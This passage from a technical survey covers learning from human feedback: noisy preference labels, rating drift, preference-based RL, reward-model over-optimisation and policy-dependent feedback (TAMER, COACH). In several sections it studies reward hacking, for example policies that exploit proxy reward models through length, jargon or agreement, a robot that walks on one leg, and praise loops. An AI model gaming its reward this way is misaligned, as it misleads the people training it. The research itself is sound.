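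Guessing the flip rate matters more here than for a classifier. Natarajan and colleagues found that setting it wrong usually had little effect on accuracy, and if both labels have the same rate there is a simple reason: the majority label stays the majority label. The size of a preference is more sensitive. The correction implies that the true share preferring A is

$$\frac{\text{observed share}-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

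If 80% of labels favour A and we assume 10% of labels are flipped, the estimated true share is 87.5%. If we assume 20% are flipped, the estimated true share is 100% and the estimated reward gap is infinite.

Robust DPO has a related weakness when each pair has only one label. Its push never falls to zero, so a policy flexible enough to memorise individual pairs can lower the loss forever by becoming more extreme on each one. The theoretical guarantee avoids this by assuming bounded parameters and enough data relative to the number of parameters.

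### One flip rate for every comparison?

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, dispute the assumption that all comparisons have the same flip rate. They argue that the chance of a mistake depends on what the rater is judging, since two long answers are harder to compare than two short ones. Their method estimates a flip rate for each pair from the length of the answers, how predictable the text is to the language model, and how far apart the model scores the two answers. It alternates between updating these rates and training the policy, much as Dawid and Skene's method alternates between estimating rater reliability and the correct labels.

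Xu and colleagues tested this by flipping labels according to such features instead of at random. With 40% of labels flipped on one dataset, a small model trained by robust DPO picked the better answer in 47.7% of clean test pairs, slightly worse than chance. The figure was 51.9% for ordinary DPO and 70.8% for the new method. The experiment favors the new method, which could use answer lengths to learn the rule behind the flips, because the researchers had built that rule from the same kind of feature. Still, it shows that a correction for random flips can fail badly when the flips follow a pattern.

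The features also include the two answers' average length and how much their lengths differ, but not which answer is longer. The method can therefore learn that labels on long answers are unreliable, but it cannot represent raters' common bias towards the longer answer.

Chowdhury and colleagues designed their loss for random flips, but even these cause trouble in some tests. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that robust DPO slowed the decline in performance on a safety dataset with up to 30% flips, but that performance still dropped noticeably at the higher rates. The preference drift that Son and colleagues describe causes a different problem, because if most labels are old, a correction for flips treats the new preference as a mistake and strengthens the old one.

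Other recent methods try to find the individual flipped labels, using the policy being trained in place of the missing second rater. In *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), a label counts mostly as correct if the policy favors the same response, as flipped if the policy clearly favors the other one, and as a tie if it favors neither by much. Training starts with ordinary DPO because an untrained policy's preferences are not a useful check on the labels. Cho and colleagues report an average win rate of 60.5% against ordinary DPO over 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. Results varied, and one small model lost to ordinary DPO on two of its seven benchmarks.

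A high win rate does not show that a method found the wrong labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this by flipping known labels in about 20,000 comparisons, and found that the corrections made by *PLC-DPO* landed on flipped labels no more often than chance. The paper's own method targets the flips better, but its win rates are also hard to explain. As the flip rate rose from 10% to 30%, ordinary DPO's win rate against a policy trained on clean labels fell from 45.9% to 34.5%, while the new method's rose from 53.4% to 55.1%. Undoing every added flip would only match the policy trained on clean labels, giving a win rate of about 50%. The gain above 50% must have another source, perhaps correcting mistakes in the original labels or gentler training.

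In all these noise tests, the researchers flipped the labels themselves. Several tests also used UltraFeedback, a dataset whose original labels come from an AI model. The tests show how the methods handle particular patterns of error, but not whether people make errors in those patterns.

### Ratings whose meaning shifts

Flip rates do not apply directly to ratings on a scale, where people differ in what they mean by a number. In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters by having 90 crowd workers watch 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to reach and press a button. Half marked each move good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10. Unknown to the workers, the second 100 clips were the same as the first 100.

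Workers gave the same good-or-bad verdict 76.3% of the time. On the 0-to-10 scale, they repeated their exact rating only 25.2% of the time, but came within one point 58.2% of the time and within two points 77.7% of the time. Two points is a generous margin on this scale, but random ratings would fall within it only 40% of the time, whereas random good-or-bad verdicts would match 50% of the time.

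Many of the changes were systematic. The average rating moved noticeably between the two halves for 74 of the 90 workers, and it rose for 48 of those 74. The robot's moves were identical in both halves, so those 48 had become more generous. On the 0-to-10 scale, a typical worker's ratings also had a significantly different distribution from those of 84% of the other workers.

The researchers' algorithm, STEADY, handles each person separately and sorts their ratings into a good pile and a bad pile:

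1. Of the first 20 ratings, those above the person's average go in the good pile and the rest in the bad pile.
2. Each new rating goes in whichever pile leaves the two further apart. The measure is how far ratings would have to move, on average, to turn one pile into the other.
3. The rating gets a weight. It counts for more if it lies beyond its pile's average, away from the other pile, and for less if it lies between the two.
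4. If the rating could plausibly belong to either pile, the lowest rating in the good pile and the highest in the bad pile change places.

A 6 can count as criticism from a rater who mostly gives 8s and 9s, or as praise from one who mostly gives 3s. The learner receives the sign (positive or negative) and the weight instead of the raw number.

Yu and colleagues trained a separate robot policy on each worker's feedback and ran each policy ten times on the real robot, with scores that could range from −50 to 14. Policies trained on STEADY's output scored on average 4.2 points higher than those trained on good-or-bad verdicts, and 5.1 points higher than those trained on raw ratings with 5 subtracted. Policies trained with a simpler scheme, which compared each rating with the average of the person's last 20, scored 6.1 points lower than STEADY's. The simpler scheme may have done badly because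 some good moves fall below the recent average during a successful run and are marked as bad.

These gains come from a single easy task, and the researchers developed the algorithm on the same ratings they used to test it. The sessions lasted only about half an hour. STEADY never discards old ratings, so it would adjust slowly to someone whose standards kept changing for weeks. Outside an experiment with repeated clips, a rise in someone's ratings might mean that the robot had improved.

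### Mistakes that every rater makes

Suppose the five chatbot answers are about drugs, Cleo is a pharmacist, and Ana and Ben judge an answer by how confident it sounds. The labels in the table stay the same, so Dawid and Skene's method still estimates Ana's and Ben's accuracy at 100% and Cleo's at 40%. It discounts Cleo's labels because she disagrees with the others, even though she is the only one who knows the subject.

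No algorithm can solve this from the labels alone. The same table could arise whether Ana and Ben are right or Cleo is. Any procedure that uses only the table gives the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. The method recovers the hidden category that best explains the raters' agreement. The developer can't tell from the labels whether that category is "contains an error" or "sounds hesitant", and has to assume one.

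Mistakes that raters only partly share can also make them look more accurate than they are. The raters described earlier were right 90% of the time on some questions and 40% on others, for an average of 70%. Two of them agree on 70% of all questions, which gives an estimated accuracy of 82% under the agreement formula. The formula assumes that errors are independent, so it counts agreement on a shared misconception as evidence of skill.

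Fixing this requires information from outside the labels, and a small set of expert-checked answers can be enough. If a rater with a true accuracy of 70% labels 100 checked items, their measured accuracy will usually fall within 9 points of 70%, which would show that the estimate of 82% is too high. Developers can also keep the checked answers fixed in Dawid and Skene's loop, so that each rater's estimated reliability depends partly on how often they agree with those answers. For a corrected loss, developers can use the checked items to estimate the flip rates, including separate rates for missed errors and false alarms.

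Which items developers check matters as much as how many. If a bias affects 2% of answers, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them. Developers do better to check the kinds of answers where they suspect raters share a mistake, as Hosking and colleagues did with assertive answers. The checks also need to rest on facts that someone can look up. Experts often disagree about preferences, so one expert's preference is a poor standard for judging anyone else's accuracy.

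## Why is a dataset collected once not enough while the learner is still changing?

Even perfect labels cover only what the learner was doing when someone collected them, and training changes what it does. Once a robot that used to fall over starts to walk, improving its walk requires comparisons between ways of walking, which the old data don't contain.

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish online learning, where the learner gathers data by acting, from offline learning, where it has only a fixed record of past behaviour. They warn that the fixed record may leave out many situations, and that the behaviour in it may differ from the behaviour the learner should end up with.

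Optimising a reward model makes this worse, because the policy moves towards the responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose a reward model scores 99 responses in 100 correctly and gives the other one an extremely high score. If a chatbot writes 100 candidate responses and the reward model picks the best, there is a 63% chance that it picks an overrated one. With 500 candidates, the chance is over 99%. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, since it makes high-scoring responses more likely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimised policy's responses.

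### Training with comparisons from non-experts

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that comparisons from non-experts could train policies for fairly complex tasks. Their method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
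2. A person compares pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from the policy's behaviour.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds per comparison. They could call a tie or say that they couldn't tell. The reward model scores each moment of a clip, and the Bradley-Terry formula compares the two clips' totals. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, so that one careless click on an obvious pair affects the reward model less. They trained several reward models at once and mostly asked raters about pairs on which those models disagreed.

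On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons of clips per task nearly matched reinforcement learning with the real reward function. Human labels were usually at least half as useful as labels from a program that always picked the clip with more real reward, and on some tasks they were just as useful. On the task with Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels worked better than the program's, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips where the robot stood upright.

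Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. Training on human labels often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer labels from the program. In Q*bert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the policy beat standard reinforcement learning because raters rewarded any progress towards passing another car, while the game rewards only the pass.

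The feedback took people between fifteen minutes and five hours per task, and they judged less than 1% of what the policy did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, with 900 comparisons in under an hour. They gave the feedback themselves for the backflips and for two of the eight robot tasks. Each result from human feedback comes from a single training run.

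"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested which parts of its method mattered by removing them one at a time, with a program labeling the comparisons instead of people. The version that collected all its comparisons at the beginning of training did poorly. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. More careful raters would not have helped, because the program's labels were already correct.

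A policy that has just started learning Pong mostly misses the ball, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and very few winning shots. A reward model could learn from them that missing is bad, but hardly anything about scoring. Once the policy stopped missing, it could not earn any more reward from the model. A few comparisons between an endless rally and a winning shot could have corrected this, but nobody could have made those comparisons at the start because the policy could not yet do either.

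### When stored rewards go out of date

Collecting comparisons throughout training creates a technical problem, because each update to the reward model changes the reward for behaviour the learner has already stored. For example, an early reward model might give a robot 0.8 per step for kneeling, since kneeling is better than lying on the floor. After more comparisons, the model might give only 0.2, but the learner's stored steps would still have a reward of 0.8.

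How much this matters depends on the algorithm. Value-based methods learn to estimate the total future reward from each situation, and they usually reuse old experience many times. For each stored step, they push the estimate towards

$$r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

where $r_t$ is the stored reward, $V(s_{t+1})$ is the estimated value of the next situation, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, kneeling forever is worth 80 at the old reward and 20 at the new one. The outdated 0.8 therefore inflates the estimate by 60, even though it is off by only 0.6 per step.

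Policy-gradient methods collect a batch of behaviour with the current policy, score it with the current reward model, adjust the policy and discard the batch. Christiano and colleagues chose these methods because old rewards never accumulate. They still had to adjust a setting that encourages random exploration, because one of their algorithms can explore too little when the reward keeps changing. The main drawback of policy-gradient methods is the wasted experience, especially for a physical robot.

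*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) describes a simple way to keep using old experience. The robot first explores without human feedback, earning reward for reaching situations unlike those it has already seen. A teacher then compares clips of its behavior, and the reward model learns from the comparisons. The updated reward model rescores every stored step, which takes computing power but no human time. The policy and the value estimates learn from the rescored data until the next round of comparisons.

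They tested the parts of the method on a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk, using 1,400 comparisons made by a program and ten runs of each version. Rescoring improved performance significantly, and exploring first improved it further. On three walking and running tasks, the full method with 1,400 comparisons matched the same algorithm trained on the real reward. A version of Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer policy-gradient algorithm did worse than that algorithm trained on the real reward, even with 2,100 comparisons. But the two methods also differ in how they explore and how they choose which clips to compare, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of reusing experience. Neither team compared the two kinds of algorithm on the same changing reward with everything else equal, so the argument that policy-gradient methods tolerate a changing reward better rests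 mostly on how those methods work.

Human trainers, who were the study's authors, needed only 50 comparisons to teach a backflip. They also used 200 to correct the gait of a robot that had earned the maximum score on a hand-written reward function by walking on one leg. Rescoring past experience with a new reward model doesn't help if the trainer's preferences have changed, because the new model still has to fit the old comparisons.

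### Over-optimisation

In the Pong experiment, the reward model had seen too little of the game. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to language models as they are optimised harder against a fixed reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They treated its "gold" score as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then fitted smaller proxy reward models to 90,000 of these pairs and optimised policies against the proxies.

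The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This is over-optimisation, and Lambert describes it as the recurring shape of RLHF training runs. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The first formula applies to picking the best of $n$ responses by proxy score, and the second to reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ in the first formula, the gold score peaks at 1 when $d=2$, which means picking the best of about 150 responses, and falls back to its starting value of 0 at $d=4$.

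Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike anything in the training data. For instance, longer answers might always be better in the data, so the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any the reward model was fitted to. Random error in the proxy doesn't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise of the same variance, both normally distributed around zero. The average gold score is then 1 for responses with a proxy score of 2, and 2 for those with a proxy score of 4. It rises half as fast as the proxy score, but it never falls.

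With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxy reward models did little better than chance; above that, more data helped. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. The KL penalty acted like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

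They also used the formula to estimate the benefit of fresh feedback. Suppose developers split the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and fit a new reward model before each. The total is then

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

Going from one round to two adds $0.69\,\beta d$ to the gold score, and each further doubling adds the same amount. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add across rounds, which Gao and colleagues did not test. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining reward models on updated human feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

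### How far a fixed dataset goes

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the average gain is at most

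$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the largest of $N$ draws from a normal distribution grows only with the square root of $\log N$. Letting the policy move past the limit this sets means choosing among responses that the data contain no information about. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that limit by a factor of about 1.4.

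Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable score. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is uncertain, but both imply steeply diminishing returns. They selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy. Their theory also assumes that the pairs to label are chosen without information about the rewards, so comparisons chosen during training might achieve more.

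In recent training runs, performance fell while the proxy reward rose. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where checklists of criteria replace the learned reward model, the gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600 it had fallen to about 28%, while the proxy had risen to 72%. On science questions the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose accuracy on 84 test questions dropped from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, as its proxy reward rose. The KL divergence was still below 0.01, so limiting it would probably not have prevented the drop. By the end of training, the model's answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 points.

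The overall score can improve even as a specific problem gets worse. *CriticHack* (2026) found that a robot policy can succeed at its task more often while one kind of mistake also becomes more common. A flawed proxy also doesn't always make performance fall. For example, a reward model that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them correctly (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026). An error does harm when it raises the score for something the policy can do more of, such as writing at length or agreeing with the user (the subject of a later section).

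### Does DPO avoid the problem?

DPO has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit, but it can still over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. As the policies moved further from the starting model, their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. When the penalty for moving away was weak, win rates peaked after training on only a quarter of the data.

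More labelled examples normally help a supervised learner, so a peak this early suggests that something other than ordinary fitting is happening. The DPO loss constrains only the relative probability of the two responses in each pair, so training can shift probability to responses that no rater has seen. Rafailov and colleagues also found almost no relation between how accurately a DPO model ranked labelled pairs and how good its summaries were. The usual supervised test would therefore not have shown when to stop training.

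Still, offline DPO often improves a model considerably. Because online reinforcement learning is expensive, *OffSeeker* (2026) uses offline DPO to train research agents on about 21,000 preference pairs drawn from the agent's own attempts. The practical question is how much more online training would improve the model.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how results changed with how often the model in training wrote new responses. The offline version learned from responses that the starting model had written, while the fully online version wrote new ones before every update. The paper also tested GRPO, an online reinforcement learning algorithm that favours responses scoring above the average for their prompt. All versions started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows accuracy on a set of maths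 problems and scores on two tests of general helpfulness judged by language models.

| Training | Maths (Math500) | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new responses every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO improved roughly half as much as online DPO on each test. In maths, new responses every 100 updates gave 58.9%, as good as online DPO, so constant renewal was not always necessary. On general requests, the same interval made training unstable with the settings used.

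Both versions began with responses from the same model, so the gap must have opened as the policy moved away from it. The gap may well be wider when the pairs come from a different model, as in many public datasets. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) scored how well preference pairs suited a model that answers questions about images. A negative score predicts slow learning. In a dataset of human feedback, 68.3% of pairs had negative scores, compared with 8.5% and 44.2% in two sets built from the model's own responses. These scores do not measure how much better the trained model would be.

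In Lanchantin and colleagues' training runs, an answer checker marked the maths and a fixed reward model scored the other responses. Their online DPO therefore trained on new responses without new human judgements, and it could still exploit the reward model. Responses to general requests grew longer during training because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. When the model was trained only on general requests, its maths score also fell from 47.4% to 35.0%.

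Asking people to judge new responses at every update would be slow and expensive. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which the current model writes a batch of responses before training starts or resumes, and developers mix the resulting pairs with older data. Raters can label each batch between rounds of training. How many rounds are worthwhile depends on how much the policy has to change. A language model that already writes decent summaries may need only a small adjustment, which one set of comparisons can cover, whereas a robot that starts with random movements soon behaves in ways its first comparisons don't cover.

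## Do people judge an action, or the improvement it shows?

New comparisons help a learner whose behaviour is changing only if people would still judge the same action the same way. Parents clap when a toddler takes two steps, but not when a ten-year-old does. If people judge machines this way, the label they give an action depends on how the learner has been behaving. This is called policy-dependent feedback. The clearest evidence for it comes from live training, where a person praises or scolds a robot or game character as it acts.

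### Why praise makes a poor reward

The simplest way to use live feedback is to treat it as an ordinary reward and have a reinforcement learning algorithm maximise the total. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) notes that this often produces positive reward cycles, in which the learner keeps repeating a loop of actions that earns more praise than criticism.

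Suppose a trainer wants a robot to walk to a door three steps away, and gives +1 for each step towards it and −0.5 for each step back. Walking to the door earns 3 and ends the exercise. Stepping forward and back earns 0.5 per round trip, so after seven round trips the robot has earned more than it would have at the door, and it can keep going. Each score is reasonable on its own, but together they reward stepping back and forth more than reaching the door. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example, in which a learner that is supposed to patrol a room gets a reward at each corner, and so learns to stay in one corner and keep collecting the reward there.

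In the door example, the loop earns no net reward once the trainer punishes a step back as heavily as they praise a step forward. People don't seem to do this naturally. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake, and on average 69.8% of a person's rewards were positive. Most people gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly.

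### TAMER: predict the praise, then act on it

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, avoids these loops by not adding up praise over time. It fits a model $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the feedback a person would give for action $a$ in situation $s$, and then takes the action with the highest prediction:

$$a=\arg\max_{a'}\hat H(s,a')$$

At every distance from the door, the predicted feedback is +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, so the robot walks to the door. It never gives up praise now to collect more later.

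TAMER therefore relies on trainers to consider an action's long-term consequences, as Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) explain in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. A trainer who rewarded only immediate results would teach a chess program to take every free pawn, even when doing so would hurt its position later.

Fitting $\hat H$ is ordinary supervised learning, with situations and actions as inputs and feedback as labels. It assumes that each action in each situation has one right label, apart from random error. Early and late feedback go into the same model, although the learner may have improved a great deal in between.

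### The dog experiment

MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption by having people on Amazon Mechanical Turk train a virtual dog. The dog had to walk across a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. After each step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels that ranged from a mild electric shock and scolding to praise and treats.

The researchers told each trainer that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of all three. Bad dogs walked straight across the green squares, alright dogs avoided the green but took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. The dog then did the task three times. In the first two rounds it was bad, alright or good, depending on the group, and in the last round it was alright for everyone. The table shows how the trainers scored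 the dog's first step in the last round, which was the same for all of them.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean score for the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The scores in the "bad" group differed from those in each of the other groups (p < 0.01, after correcting for multiple comparisons), while the "alright" and "good" groups did not differ reliably from each other. The evidence that the "bad" group's scores were above zero is weaker. The planned one-sided test was significant at the 5% level, but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09. The "bad" group's median is much higher than its mean, so some trainers must have scored the step well below zero.

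The experiment used one short task with a scripted dog that ignored all feedback, and MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part. It also can't show why the scores differed. The trainers may have deliberately encouraged improvement, or a detour may simply have looked good after two walks across the green. Either way, a model like TAMER's would receive the same input with a positive label from one group and a negative label from the others.

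People's judgments here depend on what the learner did before, so correcting for shifts in each person's rating scale, as STEADY does, would not be enough.

### The advantage function

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage function. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the total future reward that a learner can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be what it can expect if it follows its policy from the start, which is the average of the action values weighted by how often it picks each action. The advantage is the difference:

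$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) describe this improvement as how much better an action is than the average action taken in that situation.

Suppose a learner has three actions worth 0, 5 and 10, and that these values stay the same because the learner already behaves well everywhere else. The table shows each action's advantage for learners with different habits.

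| What the learner usually does | $V^\pi$ | Worst action (0) | Middle action (5) | Best action (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Middle action | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Best action | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

A trainer gives the middle action +5 when the learner's policy is to always take the worst action, and −5 when its policy is to always take the best, so no fixed label is right for both learners. A model trained with squared loss on equal numbers of both labels would predict 0, which is wrong in either case, and more labels wouldn't help. The label can be correct only if the model's input includes the learner's current policy.

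The table also reproduces some strategies that animal trainers use. Praise for the best action fades from +10 to 0 as the learner adopts it, so the trainer can gradually stop giving praise. Larger improvements get more praise. A mediocre action can get praise as a step in the right direction, then criticism once the learner can do better.

The gaps between actions are the same in every row. For example, the best action is always 5 ahead of the middle one, whatever the learner usually does. Preference comparisons between actions from the same situation therefore avoid the problem, if people apply the same standard to both actions.

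The advantage function doesn't fit the dog experiment exactly. A dog that repeats its usual alright behaviour has an advantage of 0, yet trainers who saw this gave −18.3 on average, lower than the score after good behaviour. Perhaps they were punishing the dog for failing to improve after two rounds of feedback.

### How COACH learns from relative feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for feedback of this kind. Many reinforcement learning algorithms have an "actor", which is the policy, and a "critic", which estimates how much better or worse each action was than usual. In COACH, the person's feedback $f$ replaces the critic and changes the policy directly:

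$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\, f\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The fraction is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action more likely, scaled up for rare actions because they receive feedback less often. Praise moves the parameters in that direction, criticism moves them in the opposite direction, and silence leaves them unchanged. COACH does not store a target value for the action, so it can treat +5 today and −5 next week as instructions to do the action more now and less later, rather than as a contradiction.

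COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[f]=Q^\pi(s,a)-v(s)$$

where $v(s)$ can be any standard that does not depend on the action. Setting $v$ equal to $V^\pi$ gives the advantage function, but other choices work too. The standard drops out on average because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely by the same total:

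$$\sum_a \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(s,a)\,v(s)=v(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Suppose a learner picks each of the three actions a third of the time and has one adjustable score per action. On average, an action's score changes in proportion to the action's probability times the difference between its feedback and the average feedback. If the trainer gives the three actions −5, 0 and +5, the best action's score rises by $\frac13(5-0)$, or about 1.7, times the step size. If a more generous trainer gives 0, 5 and 10, it rises by $\frac13(10-5)$ times the step size, the same amount.

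Trainers who scolded the dog for not improving may have had a stricter standard than the advantage function, but this tolerance lets COACH learn from them if they apply that standard to every action in the situation. The differences in feedback between actions must still be right on average, and a trainer with only +1 and −1 buttons will usually distort them. Trainers also can't see the policy, so they have to judge how the learner usually behaves by watching it.

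Shah and colleagues examined what happens when trainers give feedback other than advantages, such as the immediate reward for each action or a mark of right or wrong according to a target policy. They show that with such feedback, the original COACH can settle on a poor policy if future rewards should count for less than immediate ones, because its update contains no discount. For example, suppose one path gives a reward of 4 now and 10 a step later, while another gives 10 now and nothing later. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the first path is worth $4+10\gamma$, so it is better only if $\gamma$ is above 0.6. The original COACH behaves as if $\gamma$ were 1, so it takes the first path whatever the value of $\gamma$.

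Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by $\gamma^t$, where $t$ is the number of steps since the episode began. They prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback if the trainer is consistent. In a simulated grid world, E-COACH learned well from each kind. TAMER did badly with immediate rewards and had some difficulty with advantages, although Shah and colleagues point to other experiments in which it handled advantages well. A program supplied all the feedback in the simulation, so the experiment doesn't show which kind people give.

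### Giving credit to the right action

People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react. A robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds will have made between 6 and 24 more decisions by then, so the feedback usually arrives during the wrong action. TAMER deals with this by dividing feedback among the actions from that window. The real-time version of COACH assigns it to the action $d$ decisions ago, and also gives some credit to earlier actions through an eligibility trace $e$:

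$$e\leftarrow\lambda e+\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(s_{t-d},a_{t-d})}{\pi_\theta(s_{t-d},a_{t-d})},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha f e$$

The trace is a running record of recent actions, with each action's weight multiplied by $\lambda$ at every decision. MacGlashan and colleagues set $d$ to 6 decisions, or about 0.2 seconds, and used two traces. For feedback of +1 or −1, $\lambda$ was 0.95, so an action's weight halved in about half a second. For a special reward of +4, $\lambda$ was 0.9999, so halving took nearly four minutes. This let the trainer use +1 to praise a turn and +4 to praise a whole sequence of behaviour.

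### Robot trials, and how TAMER unlearned

The robot was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera. One of the co-authors used a Nintendo Wii controller to train it in five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder, such as following the ball or backing away when it came close. With COACH, each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, including checking that it worked.

Two of the behaviours built on earlier lessons. For one, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave feedback of +4. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. For the other, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and then turn away, taught it to do the same with the cylinder, and then put out both objects so the robot went back and forth between them. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but neither of these two,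 and it tended to forget old lessons while learning new ones.

To show why, MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case in which TAMER reliably unlearned a behaviour. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it could see the ball, and to move forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer taught it to stay with a rapid series of rewards, which TAMER adds together, and then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer rewarded it once for staying, it moved forward.

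The reward had lowered TAMER's prediction of the feedback for staying. Suppose TAMER predicted feedback of 5 for staying and 3 for moving forward. A reward of +1 pulls the prediction for staying down towards 1, and once it falls below 3, the robot moves forward. In COACH, any positive feedback makes the rewarded action more likely.

The same thing can happen when a trainer praises less as the learner improves. In the three-action example, TAMER might learn early on to predict +10 for the best action and +5 for the middle one. As the learner masters the best action, the trainer's praise for it shrinks to +4 and then +1. The prediction for the best action eventually drops below +5, while the prediction for the middle action stays at +5 because the learner no longer tries it. The learner then switches to the middle action. Stopping feedback would be safer, since the original algorithm does not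 update its model when the trainer is silent.

According to Shah and colleagues, Knox and Stone argued that TAMER can handle changing feedback because it keeps updating its predictions. This works if the learner gets new feedback on every action whose label has changed. In this example, it gets new feedback only on the actions it still takes.

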